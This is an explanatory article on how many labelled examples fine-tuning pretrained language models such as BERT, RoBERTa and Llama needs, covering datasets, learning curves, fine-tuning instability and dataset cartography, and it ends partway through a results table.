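# How much task-specific data a pretrained language model needs

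## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the choice of training examples

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text before being trained for any particular task. Engineers usually adapt it to a task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples labelled with the right answer. Labelling takes human work, so it matters how many examples fine-tuning needs, and researchers disagree about the number. Some hold that a small, well-chosen set can replace a large one full of errors and near-repeats. Others doubt that careful choosing gains much over taking examples at random. Most of the experiments concern classification, and most use BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, or its successor RoBERTa, from Facebook. Since 2025 researchers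 have also debated the question for models that reason through problems step by step.

### Learning from hidden words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their network, BERT, on a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict each of them from the words on both sides. In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy", the software picks "hairy". It replaces the word with a blank 80% of the time and with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. This mixture helps prepare the network for fine-tuning, where the text contains no blanks. Because the network cannot tell which words are genuine, it also has to keep a usable representation of all of them.

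To fill in "hairy", the network needs some grammar (an adjective fits there) and some knowledge of dogs. The original text supplies the answer, so nobody has to write one, and researchers can train on as much text as they can collect and afford to process. BERT's training made about forty passes over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped this second task, hid a new selection of words each time a passage was repeated, and used 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB.

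Labelled datasets for fine-tuning are much smaller than pretraining corpora. The University of Virginia's *Optimizing LLMs with Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the two stages for DistilBERT, a model 40% smaller than BERT and trained partly to imitate it. It reports about 25 GB of text for pretraining and about 5 MB of labelled film-review text for fine-tuning, a ratio of 5,000 to one. The 25 GB figure may be too high. Sanh, Debut and colleagues trained DistilBERT on the same corpus as BERT (*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, 2019), which Liu and colleagues put at 16 GB. With that figure, the ratio is 3,200 to one.

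### From a pair of sentences to a loss

The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It turns every token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and each layer updates every vector using all the others. Every input begins with a special marker, whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole input. For a classification task, engineers add a classification layer on top, with 768 weights for each possible label. With three labels, that makes 2,304 new weights, about 0.002% of the model. These weights start at random values, while the rest of the model starts with its pretrained values.

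Many of the experiments use a task called natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to their workers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." With this caption as the premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

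Take the couch sentence. The software joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between them, and gives each token a starting vector that combines the token itself, its position and the sentence it belongs to. Over the 12 layers "sitting" can interact with "running", and "couch" with "field". The classification layer then multiplies the summary vector by each of its three rows of weights, which yields one score per label. Suppose that early in training the scores are 0.2 for entailment, 1.0 for neutral and 0.5 for contradiction (the numbers are invented). A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

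p(label) = e^score(label) ÷ the sum of e^score over all three labels

This gives 0.22 for entailment, 0.49 for neutral and 0.29 for contradiction. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label:

loss = −ln p(contradiction) = −ln 0.295 = 1.22

A model that gave the three labels equal probability would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, so this one does slightly worse than an even guess.

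One fine-tuning step works backwards from that loss. The error signal for each score is the model's probability minus the right answer, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Here the signals are +0.22, +0.49 and −0.71, so the step lowers the first two scores and raises the score for contradiction. The backpropagation algorithm traces the error back through the layers to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss. Each parameter then changes very slightly. Devlin and colleagues averaged the signal over 32 examples per step and went through the training data three times. Fine-tuning the smaller BERT took at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU machines, whereas pretraining it had taken four days on four of them.

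The same arithmetic suggests that the choice of examples could matter. Once the model assigns contradiction a probability of 0.95, the error signal for that score has shrunk from 0.71 to 0.05, and the couch pair barely changes the parameters. A large training set may contain many such pairs. But if a worker had mislabelled the couch pair as an entailment, a competent model would show a high loss on it step after step, and each step would push the parameters the wrong way. The loss alone may not distinguish a labelling mistake from a difficult but instructive example.

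### The datasets that recur

SNLI, the corpus that Bowman and colleagues built, has 550,152 training pairs. Crowd workers saw a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, so the label records what the writer intended. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same procedure for MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 392,702 training pairs start from fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides instead of captions.

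QNLI has about 105,000 training pairs (Devlin and colleagues list 108,000). Each pair contains a question and a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) derived the pairs for *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks, from an older question-answering dataset in which the location of each answer was already known, so nobody labelled them by hand.

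WinoGrande (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) tests common sense by asking a model to choose which of two names fills a gap in a sentence. In a typical item, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to choose who had less time to get ready for school. The researchers paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of near-identical sentences, had three other workers check every question, and threw out about a third. The full training set has 40,938 problems. Removing those that simple classifiers could easily solve leaves 9,248.

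SST-2, also part of GLUE, has about 67,000 training items from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The labels are based on ratings from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), in which three people rated every phrase on a slider with 25 positions. That collection has only 11,855 full sentences, so most of the 67,000 items must be sentence fragments, many of them overlapping. The count therefore overstates the number of independent examples.

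AG News has 120,000 training items, each consisting of a news article's title and short description. For *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), Zhang, Zhao and LeCun took 30,000 items from each of the four largest categories in an existing archive and used those categories as labels. An early version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists the categories as world, sports, business, and science and technology.

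These datasets are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use them. *LiME* (2026), which proposes a lightweight way to train one model on many tasks, includes SST-2 and QNLI with 5,000 training examples each. *WinoWhat* (2025) rewords WinoGrande sentences to test newer models.

### Three questions about training data

Arguments about small training sets often run three questions together.

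To find out how many examples a task needs, researchers fine-tune a model on random subsets of increasing size, varying only the number of examples. They draw these subsets from the full set, which is all the labelled training examples available for the task. Pretraining has greatly reduced the number needed, but that number always depends on the accuracy required. A subset that comes within two points of the full set's accuracy may be enough for one purpose but not for another.

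**Which examples should one keep?** Here the number of examples stays fixed and the selection changes. Removing part of the full set before training is usually called data pruning. Most methods rank the examples by a score and cut at some point in the ranking. The score often measures difficulty, meaning how badly or how inconsistently a given model handles an example during training. Other methods aim for coverage, a subset that represents all the kinds of example in the full set. These difficulty scores require labels, and usually a training run on the full set, so pruning by difficulty can save computing time later but does not reduce labelling costs.

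**How clean must the labels be?** Researchers can isolate the effect of wrong labels, called label noise, by keeping the examples the same and correcting or corrupting their labels. Label noise is common enough to matter. When other workers rechecked a tenth of SNLI, the label chosen by the pair's writer failed to win a majority on about 9% of the pairs.

If a thousand good examples beat a hundred thousand ordinary ones, it might be because the extra examples were redundant, because someone chose the thousand well, or because many labels in the larger set were wrong. A company deciding how to spend its money would want to know which. If the extra examples were redundant, it could have stopped collecting sooner and would not have needed a selection method. If the labels were wrong, it would need better annotators.

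### What a fair test requires

A method for selecting training examples should be compared with a random baseline, a model trained on a randomly drawn subset of the same size. If a model trained on a selected third of the data matches one trained on all of it, a randomly chosen third might have matched it too. When Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered WinoGrande to remove statistical giveaways, they ran a similar check by also cutting the dataset down at random, to see whether shrinking it would be enough by itself.

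Comparing training sets of the same size also keeps the amount of training equal. With 32 examples per step and three passes over the data, a thousand examples give fewer than a hundred steps, while the full MultiNLI set gives nearly 37,000. A model trained on a small subset can do badly because it has taken so few steps, so researchers comparing it with one trained on the full set should say whether they kept the number of passes or the number of steps the same.

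Results also depend on the seed, a number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the examples. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on a separate development set. This is reasonable for someone who wants the best possible model, but risky when comparing training sets, because the best of ten runs will tend to look better than the best of three whatever the data. Averages over several seeds are safer, and both Liu and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues report medians of five. The random baseline also needs several draws, since one random subset may do well by luck. Labels in the development set count towards the total too, so a model that learned from 100 examples, with settings tuned on several thousand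 others, has used more than 100 labels.

Repeated runs do not remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. *LiME* tests on 872 SST-2 sentences, so half a percentage point of accuracy is about four sentences. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error on a test of that size is about one percentage point.

An in-distribution test draws its examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples collected independently. Selecting training examples changes the mix the model learns from, so a selected subset needs both tests. Leaving out the most common, easiest cases may lower accuracy on a test full of such cases and still raise it elsewhere. Selection can also help on the in-distribution test and hurt elsewhere. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that people who write many problems fall into habits without noticing, and that these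 habits can give the answer away. A model that learns the habits will score well on test items by the same writers and may do poorly on items by others.

MultiNLI provides a fairly mild out-of-distribution test. Its test data cover ten genres, only five of which appear in training, so Williams and colleagues could score a model separately on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. But the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all the genres, under much the same instructions, so the hypotheses probably reflect the same writing habits even where the premises differ in style. A stricter test would use examples from other writers who followed different instructions.

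## How accuracy grows with the number of labelled examples

Until 2018, most text classifiers had to learn both the language and the task from labelled examples. Some started with ready-made vectors for single words, but the rest of the network started from random values. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, measured how many labelled examples pretraining could replace. Their method, ULMFiT, came out some months before BERT and used an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. The network first learned to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. It then did the same with texts from the task, such as film reviews, ignoring their labels. Finally, it learned to classify texts from labelled examples.

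A pretrained network that adjusts all its layers at once to a handful of labels tends to lose what it learned from general text. Howard and Ruder therefore trained only the last layer at first, then began training one more layer with each pass through the data. They also made each layer's learning rate 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above, so lower layers changed more slowly. Combined with a learning rate that rose briefly and then fell, these methods cut the error on IMDb, a set of 25,000 film reviews, from 6.9% to 5.0%.

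With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000 IMDb reviews or 2,000 AG News items. The paper's abstract reports matching a network trained on 100 times as much labelled data, but that result also required 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. On AG News, adding 100,000 unlabelled items raised the ratio from 20 to 50. Unlabelled text is often easy to find, but there may be very little for a task such as classifying a rare kind of legal clause. Howard and Ruder also tuned their settings on labelled IMDb reviews outside the training set, so the IMDb result used more than 100 labels.

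Pretraining helped much less where labels were plentiful. On TREC-6, a set of 5,500 questions labelled by answer type, pretraining cut the error from 10.7% to 5.7%. On the much larger AG News dataset, the error fell only from 5.5% to 5.4%. A pretrained network reached a given accuracy with far fewer labels, but a network without pretraining almost caught up given enough labels.

### A few hundred adjustable numbers

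BERT and RoBERTa soon replaced ULMFiT, and their size made it harder to explain why small training sets worked. The larger RoBERTa has about 355 million parameters, so it could fit 3,700 labelled sentence pairs in countless ways, most of them useless on new pairs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed that fine-tuning needs only a tiny part of this flexibility.

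Imagine a mixing desk with 355 million dials and 200 sliders, each slider wired at random to all the dials. Someone who may touch only the sliders can still turn every dial, but only in the combinations that the wiring allows. In symbols:

θ = θ₀ + Pφ

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, φ is a much shorter list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random transform that converts φ into a change in every parameter. Training starts with φ at zero, so the pretrained model is initially unchanged, and adjusts only φ. For d = 1,000, storing P as an ordinary matrix would take 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random transform that doesn't need such a matrix.

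A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that solves the task well enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning, and called the result d90. If ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the restricted model must reach 76.5%. For each model and dataset, they ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates each time.

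The first two datasets contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the two mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs, and QQP, which consists of questions from the website Quora, has about 363,000. To reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, the larger RoBERTa needed only 207 trainable numbers for MRPC and 774 for QQP, while the smaller BERT needed 1,608 and 8,030. This standard is lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy on a two-way task, the restricted model needs only 81%, and always choosing the more common answer already gives at least 50%. Gaining the last few points of accuracy may take many more than 207 numbers.

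Pretraining seems to be the reason d90 is so small. Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained the smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured d90 on six tasks after every 10,000 steps. d90 fell steadily, although the model saw none of the six tasks during pretraining, and it stayed higher for the harder tasks. Among more than a dozen published models, the larger ones tended to have a lower d90. Those models differ in their training texts and methods as well as in size, because training one design at many sizes would have required too much computing.

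The link to the number of labels comes from a bound on the error:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

In this formula, m is the number of labelled examples, and O means "up to a constant factor". Only the ratio of d to m matters, not the total number of parameters, so a model that needs an eighth as many trainable numbers gets the same guarantee from an eighth as many labels. On MRPC, the larger RoBERTa needs about an eighth as many trainable numbers as the smaller BERT (207 versus 1,608). Because of the square root, additional labels have diminishing returns, and halving the last term for a given model takes four times as many labels.

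An engineer cannot use the bound to decide how many labels to buy, because its constant is unknown and the real error may be far below it. The bound also holds only for models trained through the sliders. Ordinary fine-tuning moves every parameter, and Aghajanyan and colleagues did not establish whether those changes stay within a similarly small set of directions. Their supporting evidence is a correlation across versions of RoBERTa. Versions with a lower d90 did better on new examples and had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, but longer pretraining could have caused both the lower d90 and the better results.

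### When a small fine-tuned model overtakes a prompted one

Engineers with few labels can also skip fine-tuning and describe the task to a large general model in a prompt. Adding labelled examples to the prompt is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) looked for the number of labels at which a small fine-tuned model matches a larger prompted one. The version published in November 2025 covers eight models.

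Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on eight classification datasets, using from about 10 labels up to the full set. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with a new random split of the data, new training examples and new starting weights each time. They also prompted Flan-T5, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, with 20 repeats for most models and 10 for GPT-4o-mini. They fine-tuned three of these prompted models on the same labels, written out as prompts with answers, which they call instruction-tuning.

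On average, the small models overtook prompting once they had 10 to 500 labels, and in-context learning once they had 100 to 2,000. The paper's title gives a single figure of 100. The table below compares the best model of each approach. The first number in each cell is the break-even point for average scores, and the number in brackets also accounts for variation between runs.

| Dataset | Task | Labels to match prompting | Labels to match in-context learning | Labels to match instruction-tuning |
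|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment, 2 classes | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) | 20,000 (never) |
| MRPC | same meaning or not, 2 classes | 350 (500) | 375 (700) | 750 (1,750) |
| CoLA | grammatical or not, 2 classes | 350 (700) | 500 (never) | 1,800 (never) |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions on a passage, 2 classes | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) | 5,000 (7,500) |
| AG News | news topic, 4 classes | 40 (60) | 300 (800) | 2,500 (never) |
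| TREC | question type, 6 classes | 30 (50) | 250 (600) | 200 (900) |
| SNIPS | user's intention, 7 classes | 30 (40) | 50 (never) | 40 (never) |
| DBPedia | topic, 14 classes | 40 (40) | 50 (100) | 100 (500) |

In the prompting column, the four datasets with more than two classes need 30 or 40 labels to break even and the four binary ones need at least 350, so none is near the average of 100. An engineer who planned on that average would label more than twice as many examples as TREC needs and about a fortieth of what BoolQ needs.

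Pecher and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the number of classes and the amount of language understanding a task demands. Their datasets cannot separate the two, because all the tasks with many classes involve classifying topics, question types or intentions, while the binary ones include grammar and reading comprehension. A break-even point also depends on how well the prompted model does. TREC's categories include "entity" and "description", and a prompted model has to infer how the dataset's makers separated them. Thirty examples may be enough to teach that convention. BoolQ has little convention to learn and requires understanding a passage well enough to answer a question about it. Even with the full BoolQ training set, BERT scored below most of the other approaches.

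#### Allowing for unlucky runs

The bracketed figures come from a stricter comparison. Pecher and colleagues counted the labels needed for the fine-tuned model's average score minus one standard deviation to exceed the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation. This typically doubled or tripled the number of labels. On SNIPS, the average score for fine-tuning overtook that for in-context learning at 50 labels, but fine-tuning never passed the stricter test, even with all 15,000. Much of the variation came from the prompted model, whose scores depended heavily on which examples were randomly chosen for the prompt.

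If scores follow a bell curve, about one run in six falls more than a standard deviation below the average, so the stricter test is not a worst case, although Pecher and colleagues call it one. The label counts in the table exclude the fifth of each dataset that they set aside for validation.

#### Newer and larger models

All the prompted models date from 2024 or earlier. Pecher and colleagues gave them all the same prompt, developed on Mistral-7B, so the other models may have performed below their best. Better prompts and stronger models would raise the break-even points. Some of the general models had probably seen the datasets in training, which made them harder to beat, and newer models may have seen them too. The balance between prompting and fine-tuning may differ in languages with little training text. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) compared large language models with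 smaller fine-tuned ones on Maltese and recommended that researchers working on such languages consider the more traditional approaches.

The break-even point matters less to someone who can fine-tune the larger model. With 10 labels, the instruction-tuned models came close to the scores they reached with the full set. However, they take more computation to run. Pecher and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning and testing BERT or RoBERTa takes about a fifth of the computation needed just to test Llama-2 by prompting.

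### Why small training sets give unstable results

Part of the variation in fine-tuning results comes from the training procedure. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2020 that BERT's accuracy could change dramatically when only the random seed changed. Like several other groups, they linked this to small training sets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow tested that explanation on the larger version of BERT in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020). They counted a run as failed if the final model was no better than always giving the most common answer.

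"On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT" drew 1,000 examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI and fine-tuned with 25 seeds per dataset. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full sets. The paper then reports training on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full set would have taken. On QNLI, this raised the number of steps from about 190 to nearly 20,000, or more than 300 passes over the same examples. Only one run then failed, on CoLA. Accuracy remained lower than with the full sets, so having fewer examples did reduce accuracy, but the short training caused the failed runs.

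In a failed run, the model barely learns its training examples. The loss stays near ln 2, or 0.69, the same as random guessing on a two-way task. Mosbach and colleagues found that the error signal passed back through the network nearly vanished before it reached the lower layers, so only the top layers kept changing. They also found forgetting of pretraining in the top layers, but they argue that it results from the failed training, contrary to an earlier theory that it causes the failure.

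One cause was an omission in BERT's original training recipe. The standard training algorithm, Adam, scales each step using running averages of recent error signals and of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the average of the squares takes much longer to recover. Since the algorithm divides by the square root of that average, its early steps come out too large. Adam normally corrects for this by multiplying step number t by

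√(1 − 0.999^t) ÷ (1 − 0.9^t)

At step 10 the correction factor is 0.15. Devlin and colleagues' recipe omitted the correction, which made that step about 6.5 times as large as it should have been. Even at step 190, where a run on 1,000 examples ends, the factor is only 0.42. Every step of a short run is therefore too large, while a run of 20,000 steps has plenty of time to stabilize. The recipe raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, but this was often not enough for the larger BERT.

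Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction, kept the learning rate small and trained for 20 passes instead of three. On CoLA, which has about 8,600 training sentences, the average score over 25 seeds rose from 45.6 to 62.1 and the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8. On RTE, an entailment dataset of about 2,500 pairs, average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. The best CoLA score rose only from 64.6 to 65.3, so most of the gain there came from preventing failed runs. Longer training did no harm, even when the loss on the training examples was almost zero. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the correction and longer training at about the same time.

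Even with the new recipe, runs that fitted the training examples equally well still scored differently on new ones. This difference probably explains more of the variation in Pecher and colleagues' results than failed training does, because they used the smaller BERT and RoBERTa, and Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the smaller BERT. Pecher and colleagues also drew new training examples for every run, and with 10 or 20 labels the choice of examples can change the score a great deal. They trained for at most ten passes, which is only 30 steps with 10 labels in batches of four, so the scores with the fewest labels may understate what fine-tuning can do.

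Failed runs can also make a subset of ambiguous examples look uninformative when the model simply did not train on it.

### Learning curves for thirty tasks

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, repeated the counting exercise with a larger and more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about 8 billion parameters. They collected 30 tasks, from sorting bank customers' queries to spotting side effects in medical reports, and fine-tuned all the parameters on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples. Every run could last up to 500 steps, so results on the small sets were not held back by short training. To keep the test realistic, they limited the validation set to a fifth the size of the training set.

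| Training examples | Average gain over the untrained model, in points | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.5 | 67.0% |
| 100 | 18.0 | 70.2% |
| 200 | 23.3 | 78.4% |
| 500 | 32.2 | 81.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.0 | 87.2% |
| 2,500 | 40.0 | 92.3% |
| 5,000 | 41.2 | 93.7% |

Je and Raffel label the averages as raw accuracy, but the numbers only make sense as gains over accuracy before fine-tuning. In their results for the separate tasks, accuracy averages 49% before fine-tuning and 91% at best, a difference of 42 points. If the averages are gains, 50 examples give more than a third of the gain from 5,000, and 1,000 examples give seven eighths of it. On the tasks with enough data for 10,000 examples, the extra 5,000 added very little.

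Where the curve is flat, the break-even point is also sensitive to small changes in the prompted model's accuracy. Median accuracy rises by 1.4 points between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. On such a curve, a fine-tuned model that matches a prompted model at 2,500 examples would need 5,000 to match one that is 1.4 points more accurate.

The averages combine tasks that differ greatly. On some, 50 examples produce most of the improvement, while on others accuracy hardly changes until the training set passes a certain size, then rises quickly. Starting accuracy is a poor predictor of which pattern a task will follow. The model started at 62% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 60% on Hyperbaton, which asks which order of adjectives is correct. It improved quickly on Hyperbaton and slowly on WiC, although WiC had less room for improvement.

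Some of the quick gains may come from learning the answer format rather than the task. Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly, so a correct answer phrased differently got no credit. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 11% on Circa, a task of interpreting indirect answers to questions, and 25% on MMLU, a collection of four-way exam questions, which is no better than guessing. A few dozen examples can teach the model the expected format, which Je and Raffel mention as one of the things that fine-tuning reinforces.

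#### One number for a curve

To compare tasks, Je and Raffel first rescale accuracy so that 0 is the score before fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable score, which they take to be human accuracy or the model's best result, whichever is higher. They then average the rescaled accuracy over all training set sizes up to a maximum N of 5,000:

AUC = (1/N) × Σ f(n)

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and f(n) is the rescaled accuracy with n examples. An AUC near 1 means a few examples are enough, and one near 0 means most of the improvement comes only with many examples. Across the 30 tasks, AUC ranges from 0.165 for BoolQ to 0.770 for a task about working out when someone was free during the day.

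The formula gives every value of n the same weight, but in the experiments Je and Raffel put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space. They approximate the curve on that scale by a power function:

f(x) = x^p, with p = (1 − AUC) ÷ AUC

Here x is the position along the axis, from 0 to 1. The exponent follows from the area, since the area under x^p is 1 ÷ (p + 1), and setting this equal to the AUC gives p. Assume that the axis starts at one example, so that x = log n ÷ log 5,000. The number of examples needed for a share s of the possible gain is then

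n = 5,000^(s^(1/p))

RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from English exams in China, has an AUC of 0.500, which makes p equal to 1 and the curve a straight line. Half the gain takes 5,000^0.5, or 71 examples, and 90% of it takes 5,000^0.9, or about 2,130. The same calculation for a faster and a slower task gives:

| Task | AUC | p | Accuracy before fine-tuning and at the ceiling | Examples for half the gain | Examples for 90% of the gain |
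|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 0.660 | 0.52 | 57%, 93% | 9 | 1,030 |
| RACE | 0.500 | 1.00 | 50%, 85% | 71 | 2,130 |
| WiC | 0.186 | 4.38 | 62%, 86% | 1,440 | 4,080 |

The estimate of nine examples for QNLI lies below the smallest set that Je and Raffel tried, so it is safest to read it as "fewer than 50". The estimate also depends on the scale, because the same exponent applied on an ordinary axis would give about 1,300 examples. The number of examples needed for half the gain differs enormously among the three tasks, but the number needed for 90% differs only by a factor of four, so a task that improves quickly at first can still need many more examples for the last few points.

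A low AUC can also be misleading when fine-tuning raises accuracy only slightly, because the shape of the curve is then partly noise. On BoolQ, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, so the whole rescaled curve covers five percentage points. When Je and Raffel repeated their runs with another seed, accuracy at 50 examples typically changed by about 2.8 points, more than half of BoolQ's range.

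#### Predicting the curve from 32 labels

Measuring an AUC takes thousands of labels, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to decide how many to buy. Je and Raffel looked for a way to estimate it from 32. They run the untrained model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, take the tenth on which it is least confident, and have 32 of those labelled. For each one they compute the gradient, the direction in which a training step would push the parameters. They compare the gradients in pairs using the cosine of the angle between them:

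cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (|g₁| |g₂|)

The cosine is 1 if both examples move the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and negative if they conflict. The median cosine over the 496 pairs formed from 32 examples measures how well the examples agree. When they agree, a training step that helps with one example also helps with the others, so a few examples should improve accuracy a lot. When they disagree, the model may have to learn many separate cases.

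For Llama, a straight line fitted to the tasks converts agreement into a prediction:

AUC = 0.310 + 0.545 × median cosine

The average task has a median cosine of 0.21, which gives an AUC of 0.42. Je and Raffel tested the method on each task in turn after fitting the line to the other 29, and the predictions missed by 0.086 on average, or 8.6% of the scale. Always predicting the average AUC of the other tasks would miss by about 0.13, so using the agreement between gradients removes about a third of that error. Je and Raffel instead compare their result with an error of 0.391, which comes from assuming that nothing improves before 5,000 examples, though few people would assume that. Their other candidates, such as the model's confidence or the size of its gradients, do no better than guessing the average.

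An error of 0.086 can still change a labelling plan. If a task's true AUC is 0.500 and the prediction is off by that much, the estimated number of examples needed for half the gain could be anywhere from 24 to 185 instead of 71. For 90% of the gain, the range is proportionally narrower, from about 1,540 to 2,710.

The method also assumes that the model reaches the ceiling by 5,000 examples. On MNLI, Je and Raffel set the ceiling at the human score of 92%, but the fine-tuned model never got past 87%. The power function for MNLI gives 87% at about 1,600 examples and keeps rising towards 92%. The gap is larger on MMLU, where the model reached 65% and the ceiling was 90%. The line also must be refitted for each model family, which means fine-tuning on many tasks before the first prediction.

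Je and Raffel compare the prediction method with labelling in stages, which means adding examples and retraining until the model is good enough. To reach 95% of the ceiling, labelling in stages takes five extra training runs on average and wastes no labels. Using the prediction takes one extra run but wastes 1,115 labels, so it saves money only if a training run costs more than about 280 labels. For a target of 70%, the prediction wastes 219 labels and saves two runs, which lowers the threshold to about 110 labels per run. Labelling in stages is the better choice where experts do the labelling and training is cheap.

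## Training RoBERTa on the third of its data it found ambiguous

The label counts so far all come from randomly chosen examples, and choosing them carefully might work better. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on a full dataset and recorded its prediction for every training example after each pass. They then trained a fresh copy on the third of the examples whose predictions had fluctuated most. This copy roughly matched a model trained on the full dataset on three of four datasets, and it did better on all four when the test examples came from other sources. Many later papers on choosing fine-tuning data start from this result.

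### Confidence and variability

The method needs only the probability that the model gives to the correct label at the end of each pass. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

confidence: μ = (1/E) × Σ pₑ

variability: σ = √((1/E) × Σ (pₑ − μ)²)

Here E is the number of passes and pₑ is the probability after pass e. For an example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 over four passes:

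μ = (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.55

σ = √((0.35² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.35²) ÷ 4) = √0.0925 = 0.30

An example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 has the same confidence but a variability of only 0.05. Variability cannot exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.22 at a confidence of 0.95. High variability is therefore possible only in the middle of the confidence range, and a plot of all the examples, which Swayamdipta and colleagues call a data map, is shaped like a bell lying on its side.

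Most examples have high confidence and low variability, which makes them "easy to learn". One such SNLI pair has the premise "A girl sits with excavating tools examining a rock" and the hypothesis "Two men writing a draft of a speech". The label is contradiction, and the two sentences have almost nothing in common. "Hard-to-learn" examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model gets them wrong after nearly every pass. One has the premise "A group of men in a blue car driving on the track" and the hypothesis "One woman is driving the blue car". Its label is entailment, which is plainly a mistake.

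"Ambiguous" examples are those on which the model's predictions have high variability. In one, the premise describes a smiling woman in a blue apron, and the hypothesis is "The woman is wearing a red dress". The label is neutral, since she could have a red dress under the apron, but a reader might also choose contradiction. Other ambiguous examples may be perfectly clear to people. Swayamdipta and colleagues examined SNLI pairs with labels from several workers and found that the workers agreed more often where the model's confidence was high. Variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

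For the training experiments, the ambiguous subset is the third of the data with the highest variability, and the hard-to-learn subset is the third with the lowest confidence. The two can overlap heavily. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*, scored MultiNLI with a version of DeBERTaV3, a successor to RoBERTa, and used halves instead of thirds. About 47% of the examples were in neither the ambiguous nor the hard-to-learn half, so the two must have shared 93% of their examples. Later difficulty scores, such as EL2N and H-scores, rank examples on a single scale.

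### A third of the data against all of it

Swayamdipta and colleagues compared these subsets with the full set and with a random third, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Each cell in the table shows in-distribution accuracy first, then out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Dataset | Out-of-distribution test | Full set | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
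| WinoGrande | WSC | 79.7 / 86.0 | 73.3 / 85.6 | 77.9 / 87.2 | 78.7 / 87.6 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 92.0 / 61.8 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 92.2 / 63.5 |
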